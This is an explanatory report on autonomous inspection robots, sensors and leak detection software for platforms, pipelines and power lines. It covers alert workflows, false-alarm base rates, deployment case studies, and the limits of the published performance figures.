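# Autonomous Inspection Systems That Raise Alerts, and the Human Attention They Depend On

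## From sensor to person: how an alert works and why most can be false

Automated inspection uses robots, fixed sensors, satellites and software to check industrial equipment for signs of damage or malfunction. Companies that run pipelines, offshore platforms and factories use it to find leaks, overheating parts and corrosion, often in places that are hard or risky for people to reach. Most of these systems look for anomalies, which are readings or images that depart from normal, but do not repair anything. When a system finds an anomaly, it sends an alert, a message asking a person to look. That person has to decide whether the anomaly is a real fault and what to do about it.

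The evidence on how well this works comes from several fields and varies in strength. Accident investigators have reconstructed in detail how pipeline staff dealt with alarms, but they mostly study cases that ended badly. Psychologists have run controlled experiments, usually on tasks much simpler than running a plant. Published accounts of inspection robots come largely from the companies that sell them and describe successes. Some of the mathematics comes from medicine and computer security and applies in any field, but the numbers that go into it vary from one field to another.

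### One alert, from the bearing to the repair

The example in this section is a bearing that runs hot on an offshore platform with no crew. It combines details from two real deployments. *Inspection robots complete six months of offshore missions* (Mildon, 2026) describes the platform, which stands 175 km offshore and 16 km from the nearest staffed installation. Shell installed a robot there in 2024. Mildon is chief executive of ExRobotics, which makes the robot. The bearing comes from a vegetable oil plant in Amsterdam owned by the food company Cargill, where the four-legged robot Spot measured ventilation bearings that swung between 40°C and 100°C over a day, according to its maker, Boston Dynamics.

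Between the hot metal and the repair there are seven steps.

1. Sensing. The robot drives its route, stops at the bearing and takes a thermal image. Shell's robot made two rounds a day past 20 fixed points.
2. Scoring. Software turns the image into a number, such as the highest temperature on the bearing's housing or the change since last week.
3. Threshold. The software compares that number with a limit. An engineer chose the limit beforehand, so one human judgement is already in the system before any alert exists.
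4. Alert. If the number is over the limit, the software sends a message. Spot's software can do this by email or text.
5. Triage. A person reads the message and decides whether it deserves more work. For Shell's platform, engineers onshore analysed the data, and a robot supervisor more than 1,000 km away could review the alerts.
6. Verification. Somebody gathers fresh evidence, by sending the robot back, checking another instrument or travelling to the site. Cargill's technicians had Spot scan the bearings more often, and worked out that the lubricant was thickening during the day.
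7. Action. Someone with authority over the equipment changes something. At Cargill this meant a different lubricant. On the platform it could mean stopping a pump from shore or putting a technician on a helicopter.

In this example, machines do the work up to the alert and people do the rest, but that division of work can change. *Utilization of Robots for Autonomous Inspection in Offshore Unmanned Facilities* (Hara, Sakurai and Tanigawa, 2025) lists automatic "primary judgment" among the functions that a robot on an unstaffed platform needs, because round-the-clock human monitoring is hard to arrange. The paper's trial took place at a factory fitted out to resemble a platform.

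The human work can also be divided among different people. When Spot found decanters (machines that separate liquids from solids) running too hot during a night shift, the maintenance team reviewed the alerts and the plant's operators changed the settings, within minutes by Cargill's account. Verification doesn't always come before action. Shape Digital's *Compressor bearing high temperature* describes an alert from fixed sensors on a floating oil production vessel. The crew switched to a standby compressor less than three hours after the alert, and further investigation then traced the problem to cooling water leaking into the lubricating oil. Stopping the first compressor before investigating caused little disruption because a spare was available. Shape Digital, which sells the software, estimates that this avoided $800,000 in repairs.

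### The control room

Sensors on a pipeline send readings all day to a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, which shows them on screens in a control room that may be hundreds of miles away. The people at the screens, called controllers, watch pressures, flow rates and valve positions. Many can also run pumps and valves from the desk, while others have to send someone into the field. When the US Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration issued its rule on how companies should manage control rooms, it called the control room the "brain" of many pipeline systems (PHMSA, 2009).

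Leak detection software usually infers a leak from a pattern in the readings, such as more liquid entering a section of line than leaving it. The same pattern can also come from communication problems, uncertainty in the meters, or transients (temporary swings in pressure and flow after a change in how the line is running), according to the trade publisher Hart Energy. When a leak alarm arrives, the controller immediately starts checking whether the information is valid.

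So a controller may triage the alarm, verify it and act on it alone, within minutes, while running the rest of the line. But the evidence is often ambiguous, and controllers call in others to help decide, as noted in *Safety Recommendation* (2005) from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. The current federal rule for oil and other hazardous liquid pipelines, the eCFR's *Control room management*, requires each company to define what a controller may decide and do in normal, abnormal and emergency conditions. The company must also identify, every month, the safety-related points that generated false alarms, and check about once a year that its controllers have enough time to analyse alarms and react to them.

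### Four outcomes and three failures

Each automated check ends in one of four ways.

| | The system raises an alert | The system stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| There is a fault | Hit | Miss |
| There is no fault | False alarm | Correct silence |

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) applies this scheme to yes-or-no diagnoses of every kind, from tumours on an X-ray to cracks in an aircraft wing. It also explains that some errors will always occur because the evidence of a fault overlaps with the evidence of normal operation. A healthy bearing under heavy load on a hot afternoon can be warmer than a damaged one that has only just started turning, so no temperature limit will separate the two.

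Moving the limit reduces one kind of error but increases the other. For breast cancer screening, Swets and colleagues suppose that a more lenient limit raises the share of cancers found from 80% to 95%, but also raises the share of healthy women who get a false alarm from 20% to 50%. The best limit depends on the consequences of each error.

The four outcomes describe only what the machine does, so an accident can still follow a hit. People often confuse three different failures.

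An inspection system can miss a fault. On the production vessel, the bearing temperature was more than 30°C below the control room's high alarm threshold, so that alarm would not have sounded while water got into the oil. Software with a more sensitive rule detected the problem. Sometimes no detector is monitoring the equipment. In the Chalk Point pipeline accident, one of those the NTSB reviewed, the SCADA system could not monitor the line during cleaning operations.

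The person can misjudge a correct alert. Near Gramercy, Louisiana, in 1996, an alarm correctly indicated that more liquid was entering a pipeline than leaving it. The alarm appeared between two others, 11 seconds after the first and 4 seconds before the second. The controller did not read the whole text and misinterpreted it. An hour later the same type of alarm appeared alone, and the controller understood it and reacted.

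Even when the person believes the alert, nobody may act in time. The NTSB's *Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA) in Liquid Pipelines* (2005) examined 13 accidents that the board had investigated between 1992 and 2004. In ten of them some aspect of the SCADA system made the accident worse, and the principal issue was the delay between a controller's recognizing a leak and starting to limit it. The sample is small and leaves out every leak that a controller stopped promptly, so it is too limited to estimate how likely a controller is to hesitate, but it does show that recognition and response are separate events.

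Real failures can be hard to classify. In the 2000 accident in Winchester, Kentucky, controllers shut down the line two hours after the first leak detection alarm. The delay alone does not show whether they doubted the alarm or believed it and hesitated. The difference matters because each kind of failure needs a different remedy, and one remedy can undo another. Lowering the alarm threshold reduces machine misses but produces more false alarms, which makes controllers more likely to misjudge an alert. Better sensors and more skilled controllers will help little if nobody on shift has the authority to stop the pumps.

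### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a detector catches 95% of faults and gives a false alarm on 2% of healthy checks. How likely an alert is to be right also depends on the base rate, which is how often faults occur among all the things checked.

The quantity that matters to the person who receives the alert is precision, the share of alerts that turn out to be real faults. Bayes' rule gives it. Write *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate (the share of faults that raise an alert) and *f* for the false-alarm rate (the share of healthy checks that raise one). Then

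precision = (*b* × *d*) ÷ (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The top of the fraction counts real alerts and the bottom counts all alerts. The rate *f* is the share of healthy checks that raise an alert, not the share of alerts that are false, although people call both the "false-alarm rate".

For example, a site might make 1,000 checks a day, with a real fault present in one of every 2,000, or one every other day on average. The detector catches 95% of these faults, which gives 0.475 real alerts a day. It also raises a false alarm on 2% of the 999.5 healthy checks, or 19.99 a day. Precision is therefore 0.475 ÷ 20.465, or 2.3%, which means about 42 false alerts for each real one. If each alert takes ten minutes to review, the work takes 3.4 hours a day.

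The next table changes one number at a time.

| Base rate | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Alerts per day | Share that are real | Attention at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 95% | 2% | 20.5 | 2.3% | 3.4 hours |
| 1 in 2,000 | 100% | 2% | 20.5 | 2.4% | 3.4 hours |
| 1 in 2,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 1.5 | 32% | 15 minutes |
| 1 in 310 | 95% | 2% | 23 | 13% | 3.8 hours |

Perfect detection barely changes the share of alerts that are false. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a twentieth lowers that share much more, but two alerts in three are still false. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate on healthy checks must fall to about *b* × *d*, here one in 2,100, which is about as rare as a fault.

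The table's inspection volume is realistic. Cargill reports about 10,000 robot inspections a week in Amsterdam, or roughly 1,400 a day. Base rates are harder to find. The last row uses one from a Belgian brewery where, according to Boston Dynamics, Spot made 1,800 inspections a week and found nearly 150 anomalies in six months, or about one per 310 inspections. Most were leaks of compressed air and other gases, which are much more common than the failures that sink a platform or rupture a pipeline. Boston Dynamics does not report how many false alarms Spot raised or how many faults it missed, so the table's detection and false-alarm rates remain assumptions.

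The table and the calculation behind it simplify two things. The table shows the false-alarm rate falling while detection stays at 95%. Achieving that takes better evidence, such as a second sensor or a sharper image, because a stricter threshold would also miss more real faults. The calculation also assumes that checks are independent, which they are not on a robot's round. A fault missed in the morning scan may show up in the afternoon, and a pipe that heats up in the sun may set off the same false alarm every day at noon.

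The same arithmetic is an old problem in computer security. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works through a hypothetical network that generates a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave ten records each, so the base rate is one intrusion record in 50,000. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, its false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000 for two thirds of the alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, and about 2% of all alarms would be real.

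The base-rate fallacy is the human habit of ignoring the base rate. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, a result that Axelsson also found surprising.

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, reached the same conclusion about cars: collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of warnings will be true, even with a sensitive system and few false alarms per mile. In *Better Decisions through Science*, Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) explain that missing a cracked aircraft wing can kill everyone on board, which argues for a lenient threshold, but cracks are so rare that a lenient threshold produces an unworkable number of false positives.

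A detector can be useful even when most of its alerts are false. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* points out that most fire alarms are false, and people keep them because a false one does little harm and a real one saves lives. False alerts are easier to tolerate when someone can dismiss each one from a photograph in ten seconds than when each one requires a helicopter. The number of inspections also matters. Shell's robot recorded 1,997 inspection points in six months, about 11 a day. With the same 2% false-alarm rate, it would send a false alert every four or five days, and an engineer could investigate each one properly.

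Designers set pipeline leak alarms so that virtually every real leak triggers one, the NTSB wrote in 2005, and accepted false alarms as the result. After the Gramercy accident, the pipeline's operator reviewed its leak alarms and reduced them from between 150 and 200 a day to 60. Hardly any of those 60 can have been leaks. At ten minutes each, they would still take ten hours a day to check, and the controllers also had to run the pipeline. As false alarms mount up, the NTSB wrote, controllers may try to tell the true alarms from the false ones and respond only to those they think are true.

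## What is in use on platforms, pipelines and other infrastructure

Inspection machines now work on offshore platforms, on the seabed, inside pipelines and above power lines. Makers call many of them autonomous, which usually means they follow a route and collect readings without a person steering. The machines differ greatly in how often they check the same piece of equipment.

| System | What it inspects | How often | What it does without a person | Who gets the result |
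|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExRobotics robot on Shell's unstaffed platform | 20 points around the equipment | Once or twice a day, by the maker's account | Drives the route, takes readings, recharges | Engineers onshore and a remote supervisor |
| Legged robot at Equinor's Northern Lights site | Carbon dioxide levels, gauges, pumps, perimeter fence | Regular rounds, plus checks on request | Walks the route, estimates oil levels, sends gas alerts | Operators half an hour away |
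| Underwater drone at the Njord oil field | Wellheads, pipelines and other seabed equipment | On call, because it stays on the seabed for months | Runs missions that staff upload | A control centre in Stavanger |
| In-line inspection tool | The wall of a pipeline, from inside | Usually years apart | Records measurements as it travels | Analysts, then the pipeline's engineers |
| Aerial photography of power lines in California | Poles and the wires between them | Three-year cycle, with a lighter check midway in some areas | Collects images | Reviewers at the utility |

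### Robots on platforms and in plants

Shell put the ExRobotics robot on its platform after commissioning a new pump module there. According to Mildon, the maker's chief executive and the source for all the results that follow, Shell wanted fewer unplanned stoppages without sending more people offshore. The platform has no workshop, and the robot works entirely in Zone 1, an area where explosive gas is likely to be present at times. Before the installation, engineers built a copy of the platform's steel-grid flooring onshore to check that the robot could cross it, and they rehearsed routes on a digital twin, a computer model of the platform. On its rounds the robot records pressure, temperature and vibration, checks for gas and liquid leaks, and takes ordinary and thermal images.

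Over six months, the robot finished 80% of its missions without intervention and the rest after minor remote adjustments. It recorded 1,997 inspection points, travelled 9.33 km and needed no physical servicing.

Those totals do not fit the schedule. A full round covers 20 points, so 1,997 points make about 100 rounds. Two rounds a day for six months would make about 360 rounds and more than 7,000 points. Mildon also writes that the robot examined critical equipment "once or twice every day", but even one full round a day would make about 180 rounds. The distance of 9.33 km fits 100 rounds better, at 93 metres each. Over 360 rounds it would be only 26 metres each, which is very short for a tour of 20 points. Perhaps the robot visited only a few points on many of its rounds, or stood idle for part of the period. Mildon does not explain the difference. The lower count matters for faults that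 develop quickly, because 100 rounds in six months is one about every 44 hours.

In *Patrolling Robots Take Their Next Steps Offshore*, ExRobotics' commercial director told Laursen in 2025 about what seems to be the same deployment, without naming Shell. Staff left the robot on its charger and went home on the accommodation barge, and colleagues then programmed its route from an office in Kuala Lumpur. The director said the robot had operated for six months "without human intervention". If this is Shell's robot, that can only mean that nobody visited it, since one mission in five needed remote help. Visits matter more than remote help to the company's economics, because offshore repairs can cost more than the robot saves.

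The Swiss company ANYbotics makes a four-legged robot called ANYmal. About 200 of its legged robots are in use, according to the Swiss National Science Foundation's *Robot dog ANYmal gains momentum*. Most of their work has been in places without explosive gas. ANYbotics began delivering ANYmal X, a version for explosive areas, only in October 2026, and its first customers included the energy company Equinor and the ingredients maker DSM-Firmenich, according to Offshore Engineer's *ANYbotics Unleashes Four-Legged AI Robot for Oil and Gas Inspections* (2026). To keep the robot from igniting gas, its designers sealed the computer and inspection equipment in nitrogen-filled chambers and put flameproof casings around the battery and the twelve leg motors. Its sensors check pumps, compressors, valves and piping for overheating, leaks, odd noises and wear, according to MarineLink's *ANYbotics Delivers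 Explosion-Protected Inspection Robots for Offshore Energy* (2026).

ANYbotics announced in *World's Only Scalable Ex-proof Robot Inspection Solution Now Available to Industry* (2022) that customers had reserved over 500 units of its ANYmal X robot and that the first would arrive in mid-2023. The deliveries came more than three years late, and from 2023 onwards BP, Equinor, Shell, Petronas, Petrobras, BASF and SLB ran hundreds of test missions instead. Most of the evidence on ANYmal X therefore comes from trials, in which engineers prepare the site and pay closer attention than they would in routine use.

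One of these trials took place at K-Lab, Equinor's test facility inside a working gas plant. ANYbotics' *ANYmal X complete Five-Week Test Program at Equinor Lab* reports that the robot completed over 30 missions in five weeks, most of them autonomously, in heavy rain and winds of 20 metres per second. ANYbotics mentions a detailed test report with positive results and suggested improvements, but its public account includes none of the report's measurements of inspection quality.

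In another trial, the Norwegian oil company Aker BP took ANYmal X to two decks of its Valhall complex, 300 km offshore, where the inspection route covered 70 points. The company wants to run some platforms without resident staff by 2027–2029. According to Macey (2023), in *Autonomous Inspection Robot Deployed on Valhall Platform*, staff launched missions, interrupted them from an onshore control room to look at something more closely, and then let the robot resume. Aker BP also evaluated reliability, the 4G connection, and the robot's use as a first response to false alarms. Macey quotes an Aker BP engineer who called it "a good test" but gives no results, so it is unclear whether the robot settled false alarms faster or more accurately than a technician would have.

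When a robot responds to another system's alarm, it verifies the alert instead of raising it. Equans, which maintains offshore wind substations, is adding ANYmal to its service partly for this purpose. Laursen writes, without giving a source, that typically over 70% of turbine alarms are false and that these can lead to unnecessary trips offshore. A robot already on the platform can save such a trip, but the number of alarms stays the same and somebody onshore still has to look through the camera.

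Equinor has used an ANYmal robot since November 2024 at Northern Lights, a site on the Norwegian coast that receives carbon dioxide for burial under the seabed. The robot's software interprets some readings by itself. Magnus Rørvik Brandtzæg, a senior technology manager at Equinor, told Offshore Technology that one algorithm estimates from video how much oil remains in the glass of pumps that have no electronic gauge, which can reveal a leak, and another checks the perimeter fence for damage. The robot also measures carbon dioxide in the air and alerts the operators if the level is dangerous. Each of these checks covers only one kind of reading. General analysis is less advanced. ANYbotics' *ANYmal deployed at Northern Lights CCS Facility* lists automatic analysis and the reporting of anomalies as work still in progress.

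The operators at Northern Lights now create missions themselves, so they also decide what the robot looks at. Their knowledge of the site does not reach the robot unless somebody enters it. The robot, Roberta, once tripped and fell into a ditch that staff had cordoned off but had not yet added to the mission.

In 2018 the grid operator TenneT let ANYbotics test its robot ANYmal for two weeks on a North Sea platform that converts power from wind farms. *ANYmal in the Field* (Gehring, Fankhauser and colleagues, 2021), written by engineers from both companies, reports that the robot completed more than 30 autonomous missions. One mission covered 19 points in about 25 minutes. The robot spent 6 of those minutes inspecting and the rest moving around. An operator had set the normal range for each instrument beforehand, and the software reported each reading with a confidence level.

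The team then examined 385 instruments and other points of interest in three rooms. The robot could inspect 92% of those in the pump room and 85% in the water treatment room, but only 54% in the ventilation room, where many valves faced the wall. Closed doors were the biggest obstacle, because fire safety rules prevented the team from automating all of them. About half of the platform was off limits to both people and robots while the equipment was live. A more sensitive detector would not have solved these problems, because it would still have had no images of the equipment the robot couldn't reach or view. But TenneT's technicians inspected the platform only once a month, so a robot that inspects half the valves in a room every day may find a leak on one of them weeks earlier.

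Several oil companies ran offshore trials in the following years. Petronas took an ANYmal to a platform off Malaysia, and BP tested Spot for three months on its Mad Dog platform in the Gulf of Mexico, according to AOG Digital's *Meet Your New Offshore Robotic Co-workers*. BP's robot read gauges, listened to equipment and checked for methane, Offshore reported. Equinor chose a tracked machine, the Taurob Inspector, as its first autonomous robot on a platform, according to JPT's *Equinor Deploys a Robot That Can Find Its Way*. Yet Hara and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most demonstrations had been short, or had used robots that lacked explosion protection or were remotely controlled, and that there had been few long-term autonomous patrols in hazardous areas. Shell's six months are therefore unusual, even with the gap in the numbers.

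### Drones that live on the seabed

Inspecting underwater equipment normally requires a ship to lower a remotely operated vehicle on a cable and wait above it. A resident drone stays on the seabed and recharges at a docking station. Equinor signed a ten-year contract with the Italian contractor Saipem for one at its Njord field and expected the service to start in 2020 (Equinor, 2019). The drone, Hydrone-R, was deployed in 2023, according to Offshore Technology.

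The drone has since spent about 800 days on the seabed, 240 of them without a break, and Equinor has extended the contract to the end of 2034, according to Offshore Engineer's *Equinor Extends Saipem's Subsea Robotics Contract off Norway* (2026). Saipem's staff in Stavanger either steer the drone in real time or upload a mission for it to carry out alone. It inspects wellheads and pipelines and relays information about possible leaks. Brandtzæg says it now mainly checks the condition of the equipment, and expects underwater drones to turn valves later.

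The drone's main advantage is that it can inspect when a ship cannot. Saipem reports that at the end of 2025 the drone supported work on a Njord well in waves of up to 12.5 metres, when no conventional vehicle of its class could have operated. An operator who gets a doubtful leak reading in a winter storm could therefore check it the same day instead of waiting for calmer weather. Saipem also reports hundreds of missions without a support vessel, but not how many leaks or defects they found.

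Other resident or long-range vehicles are at an earlier stage. Saipem's FlatFish passed acceptance tests with the Brazilian company Petrobras, in which it inspected structures and pipelines, measured metal wall thickness and checked the electrical protection against corrosion (Laursen, *Surveys, Offshore Energy Inspections Leverage Autonomous Technology*, 2026). Equinor signed a one-year agreement to test Saab's Sabertooth (Offshore Engineer, *PXGEO Secures Equinor Deal for Autonomous Subsea Inspection Trials*, 2026).

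### Tools inside pipes and cameras above power lines

A long buried pipeline has to be inspected from the inside. Companies do this with in-line inspection tools, often called smart pigs, which fit the bore of the pipe and are pushed along by the flowing oil or gas. Some tools magnetise the steel and measure where the magnetic field leaks out, which happens where metal is missing. Others send ultrasound into the wall and time the echoes from its inner and outer surfaces to measure its thickness.

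The tool stores its measurements on board, and the crew retrieves it at the end of the section. Analysts then turn the data into a list of dents, cracks and patches of corrosion, and the company's engineers choose where to dig. Unlike the alerts a controller gets, these arrive long after the measurement and in batches of hundreds or thousands, but the engineers have time to compare them with the previous run. The method suits corrosion that grows over years. It cannot warn of a leak that starts the week after the tool has passed, so companies also need leak detection software that runs continuously.

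Electricity companies also have large networks to inspect above ground. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), in northern California, inspected 220,000 poles from the air in 2024, Plumas Sun (2025) reported. For areas with extreme wildfire risk, the company is piloting an extra check midway through its three-year inspection cycle. This check uses a smaller set of photographs chosen to show the most dangerous defects, including those on the wires between poles. PG&E also plans to use machine learning to judge which equipment needs repair or replacement, and California's wildfire safety regulator approved the plan in February 2026, according to Energy Safety (2026).

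A large inspection programme can produce more findings than repair crews can handle. Energy Safety (2025) noted in its draft approval of the same plan that PG&E had made progress on its backlog of open work orders while continuing to identify problems at the same rate. Inspection software can add to such a backlog quickly. The platform behind ANYmal X can turn a finding into a work order in a customer's maintenance system, and Spot's software can generate work orders automatically through a similar link, according to Boston Dynamics (2023). If nobody checks a false alert before it becomes a work order, a technician will discover the mistake on site.

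### What companies publish about performance

Makers and operators mostly publish figures on how much their machines do. Mildon gives missions, distance and points for Shell's robot, and Saipem gives days on the seabed. ANYbotics says more than 50 customers use its system for over 120,000 inspections a month. None of these accounts includes how many faults were missed, how many alerts were false or how much time people spent reviewing results.

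Without those numbers, an outsider cannot estimate the human work involved. If 2% of healthy checks raised a false alert, ANYbotics' customers would have about 2,400 false alerts to review each month, which would take 400 hours at ten minutes each. At 0.1%, they would have about 120 to review, which would take 20 hours, but the published total would be the same.

Misses are hard to report because a company learns that its robot missed a fault only if the fault is later found some other way. False alerts are easier to report, because a person has to look at each one and close it, and maintenance software could count them. Makers may still prefer not to publish numbers that a competitor could quote, and operators may not want to describe the faults in their plants.

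Regulation has made some figures public, mostly about costs. California's utilities commission required San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E) to break down the costs of its drone programmes for 2019–2023 into repairs, inspections, capital spending and operations. An expert for a community group disputed the spending in 2026. SDG&E replied that the expert had not denied that drones reveal hazards that traditional inspections cannot reliably find. Neither the cost categories nor this argument establishes how many of the hazards flagged by the drones were real.

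Among commercial deployments, the published results from the Belgian brewery come closest to being useful. Boston Dynamics reports that Spot found nearly 150 anomalies there in six months and that the average repair time fell from a few months to 13 days. The company gives no count of false alarms, but the shorter repair time at least shows that people acted on the findings.

Researchers publish more, including their failures. *AutoInspect* (2024) reports that a robot completed 673 of 730 planned inspection actions over 84 missions, and that people had to intervene 25 times. Twelve interventions were minor, and nine were serious, such as having to reset the robot's location. Several of the serious ones resulted from the same software bug, which appeared only after long periods of running, when heat slowed the computer. The longest stretch without a serious failure was 14 days, so a trial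 as short as TenneT's might have ended before the bug appeared.

These are failures to collect data, but a robot can also collect all its data without anyone noticing the faults it recorded. In the trial by Hara and colleagues, the robot passed the inspection test if it obtained the specified data at every point. That is a sensible first requirement, but a system could meet it and still overlook every damaged bearing in the images.

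*Harness Robotic OS* (2026) gives error rates for a four-legged robot that patrols properties for hazards. The robot detected 95% of overflowing garbage and blocked fire passages, 90% of blocked lanes, 88% of standing water and 85% of damaged facilities. The paper also reports overall rates of false positives and missed detections below 5% each. The detection and missed-detection rates cannot both be shares of real hazards, because a robot that detected at most 95% in any category must have missed at least 5% overall. The missed-detection rate may instead be a share of all the checks the robot made, most of which would have involved no hazard.

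A team testing a gas-sensing robot on Mount Etna avoided that ambiguity by placing the gas sources itself. *Large-Scale Autonomous Gas Monitoring for Volcanic Environments* (2026) reports that the robot completed all three of its missions and ran without human input over 90% of the time. It found five of the eight sources. On the crater rim, it missed two of five because the wind blew the gas away from it. The missions were a success by the measures that companies usually publish, and the researchers could count the three missed sources only because they knew where the sources were.

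## How detectors decide that something is wrong, and what they miss

A detector's definition of normal can come from an engineer's judgement, the physics of the pipe or past readings. That source largely determines which faults the detector will miss.

### Fixed limits and trends

A fixed limit, such as 110°C for a bearing or 4 to 6 bar for a gauge, is easy to understand, but it only tests whether a reading is out of range. Cargill's bearings peaked at 100°C, so a limit of 110°C would have raised no alert, even though their daily temperature swings were a sign that something was wrong.

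A trend rule compares a machine with its own past. It can pick out a bearing that runs 15 degrees hotter than last week but is still well below the limit. But it can miss slow damage. If a bearing warms by half a degree a week and the software always compares it with the week before, the change never looks large. Comparing it with readings from when the bearing was new solves that problem, but a hot summer or a heavier load can then set off a false alarm.

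Acoustic sensors work in a similar way. Pressurized gas escaping from a punctured pipe gives off tones too high for people to hear, and software can raise an alert when sound at those frequencies rises above the background. *Wireless Gas Leak Detection and Localization* (Chraim, Erol and Pister, 2026) points out that weather hardly affects these sensors, but that they don't show how large the leak is or where it started.

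Pipeline leak detectors usually measure pressure, which falls a little when a leak opens. Once the flow is steady, the SCADA system compares the pressure with a lower limit. *Leak Detection Study* (Shaw, Phillips and colleagues, 2012), written for the US pipeline regulator, describes this as by far the most common method, because the pressure sensors are almost always there already. At best it catches large ruptures, and a leak near either end of the line barely changes the pressure. A more refined version keeps two running averages of the pressure, over a short and a long period, and tests whether they differ by more than chance would explain. The engineer then sets a confidence level instead of a pressure limit.

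A sudden leak also sends a drop in pressure along the pipe in both directions, at the speed of sound in the liquid. The size of the drop is

Δp = ρ × a × Δv

where ρ is the liquid's density, *a* is the speed of the wave and Δv is the sudden change in the speed of the flow. In oil with a density of 850 kg per cubic metre and a wave speed of 1,000 metres per second, a change of one centimetre per second gives a drop of 8,500 pascals, less than a tenth of atmospheric pressure.

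Two sensors can locate the leak from the difference in arrival times. Suppose they are 20 km apart and the wave reaches the western one six seconds before the eastern one. At 1 km per second, it travelled 6 km less to the western sensor, so the leak is 7 km from that sensor. But the wave passes only once, so the software has to read the pressure tens or hundreds of times a second. Shaw and colleagues also note that the pressure drop is often close to the normal noise in the line. A pinhole that grows over weeks produces hardly any wave.

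### Balancing what goes in against what comes out

Liquid that enters a pipeline must either leave it or stay inside. Leak detection software uses this by calculating

imbalance = inflow − outflow − change in stored volume

over a set period. Without a leak, the result should be zero apart from measurement errors. The software compares it with a tolerance and raises an alarm if it is larger.

The stored volume is the difficult part, because the contents expand and contract with temperature and pressure and no instrument measures the total. The better systems estimate temperature and pressure along the whole line, calculate the density at each point and add up the contents. The basic ones ignore changes in the stored volume and wait for the loss from a leak to grow larger than those changes could be. The wait has to be long during startup, when the pressure or the product changes, and on most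 gas pipelines most of the time.

A short calculation shows how small a leak this method can detect. Let *Q* be the flow through the pipe, *ε* the combined error of the meters as a share of that flow, *δ* the uncertainty in the stored volume and *T* the length of the period. Errors alone can produce an imbalance of up to *ε* × *Q* × *T* + *δ*, so the tolerance has to be at least that large. A leak of *q* barrels a day loses *q* × *T* barrels, which exceeds the tolerance only if

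*q* > *ε* × *Q* + *δ* ÷ *T*

A longer period reduces the second term but not the first. The next table assumes a line that carries 100,000 barrels a day (a barrel is 42 US gallons) and whose stored volume is uncertain by 100 barrels.

| Period | Smallest detectable leak, meters good to 0.25% | Lost by the time of the alarm | Smallest detectable leak, meters good to 1% | Lost by the time of the alarm |
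|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2,650 barrels a day | 110 barrels | 3,400 barrels a day | 142 barrels |
| 6 hours | 650 | 163 | 1,400 | 350 |
| 1 day | 350 | 350 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 1 week | 264 | 1,850 | 1,014 | 7,100 |

Slower leaks spill more before an alarm. With the better meters, a leak of 264 barrels a day spills about 78,000 gallons in the week it takes to detect, while one ten times as fast spills under 5,000 gallons in its first hour. A leak of 200 barrels a day stays within the tolerance, so this software would not raise an alarm however long the leak ran.

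A transient flow model addresses the uncertainty in the stored volume. It repeatedly solves the equations for conservation of mass and momentum along the pipe, using the measured conditions at the ends, and predicts what the remaining instruments should read if nothing is leaking. A lasting difference suggests a leak. When a pump starts, the swing in pressure throws off a simple balance, but the model accounts for it. In their draft, Shaw and colleagues wrote that a detailed model shortens the time needed to detect a leak of a given size, but that the accuracy of the instruments still limits how small a leak it can find. They added that flow meters with a reliable accuracy better than about 1% are hard to find.

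Two trade associations, the American Petroleum Institute and the Association of Oil Pipe Lines, disputed this (API/AOPL, 2012). They replied that even a bad meter is accurate to within 0.5%, and that the meters companies use when oil changes hands can achieve 0.25%. They argued that meters are already more accurate than the models' flow calculations, so better meters would not help. In terms of the formula, the two sides disagree about which term is larger. A company can find smaller leaks by buying better meters if the larger term is the meter error, but it needs a better model or more sensors along the line if the larger term is the stored volume. The associations also questioned whether accuracy is the right measure, since some statistical methods depend more on a meter's repeatability. If a meter always reads 1% high, the software can subtract the constant error.

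Both sides accepted that some leaks are too small for the software to detect. API/AOPL judged that these probably included a spill of 38,640 gallons from an Amoco pipeline and another of about 30,000 gallons from a Magellan pipeline.

Because each method misses different leaks, German rules require most oil and gas pipelines to have two independent leak detection systems that work on different physical principles. The rules also require provision for small, creeping leaks and for periods when nothing is flowing. Shaw and colleagues found that operators in the United States very rarely installed more than one system.

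### Detectors that learn from examples

A learned detector scores each new reading or image by its distance from a collection that an engineer has gathered during normal operation. PatchCore, a detector for inspection photographs, divides normal images into small patches and stores a numerical description of each. For a new image, it finds the closest stored match to every patch and uses the distance of the worst match as the score. It needs no examples of faults, which suits equipment that rarely fails. But a fresh coat of paint may score high because it is unfamiliar, and damage that resembles something in the normal images may score low.

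When engineers have examples of faults, they can train a classifier to separate them from normal readings. Published tests of these classifiers often report near-perfect accuracy. Suleiman, Serpoosh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection*, re-examined a study from their own research programme that had reported 100% accuracy. Its data came from a six-metre loop of pipe carrying air and water, with two small holes that could be opened to create a leak. The researchers had recorded the pressure for 30 seconds at each combination of air speed, water speed and leak state. They trained the classifier on the earlier part of the data and tested it on the later part, so the classifier had already seen every combination of speeds in the test.

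The audit trained the classifier on 14 of the 15 combinations and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each combination. Accuracy fell from 93% on familiar combinations to 59% on the ones left out. Some of the errors were confusions between one open hole and two, which would matter less to a controller than a missed leak. But the classifier also raised a false alarm on 34.1% of the five-second windows without a leak, and missed the leak in 10.2% of the windows with one. If software checked a leak-free pipeline every five seconds and sent an alert whenever the classifier reported a leak, a 34.1% false alarm rate would mean about 245 false alarms an hour.

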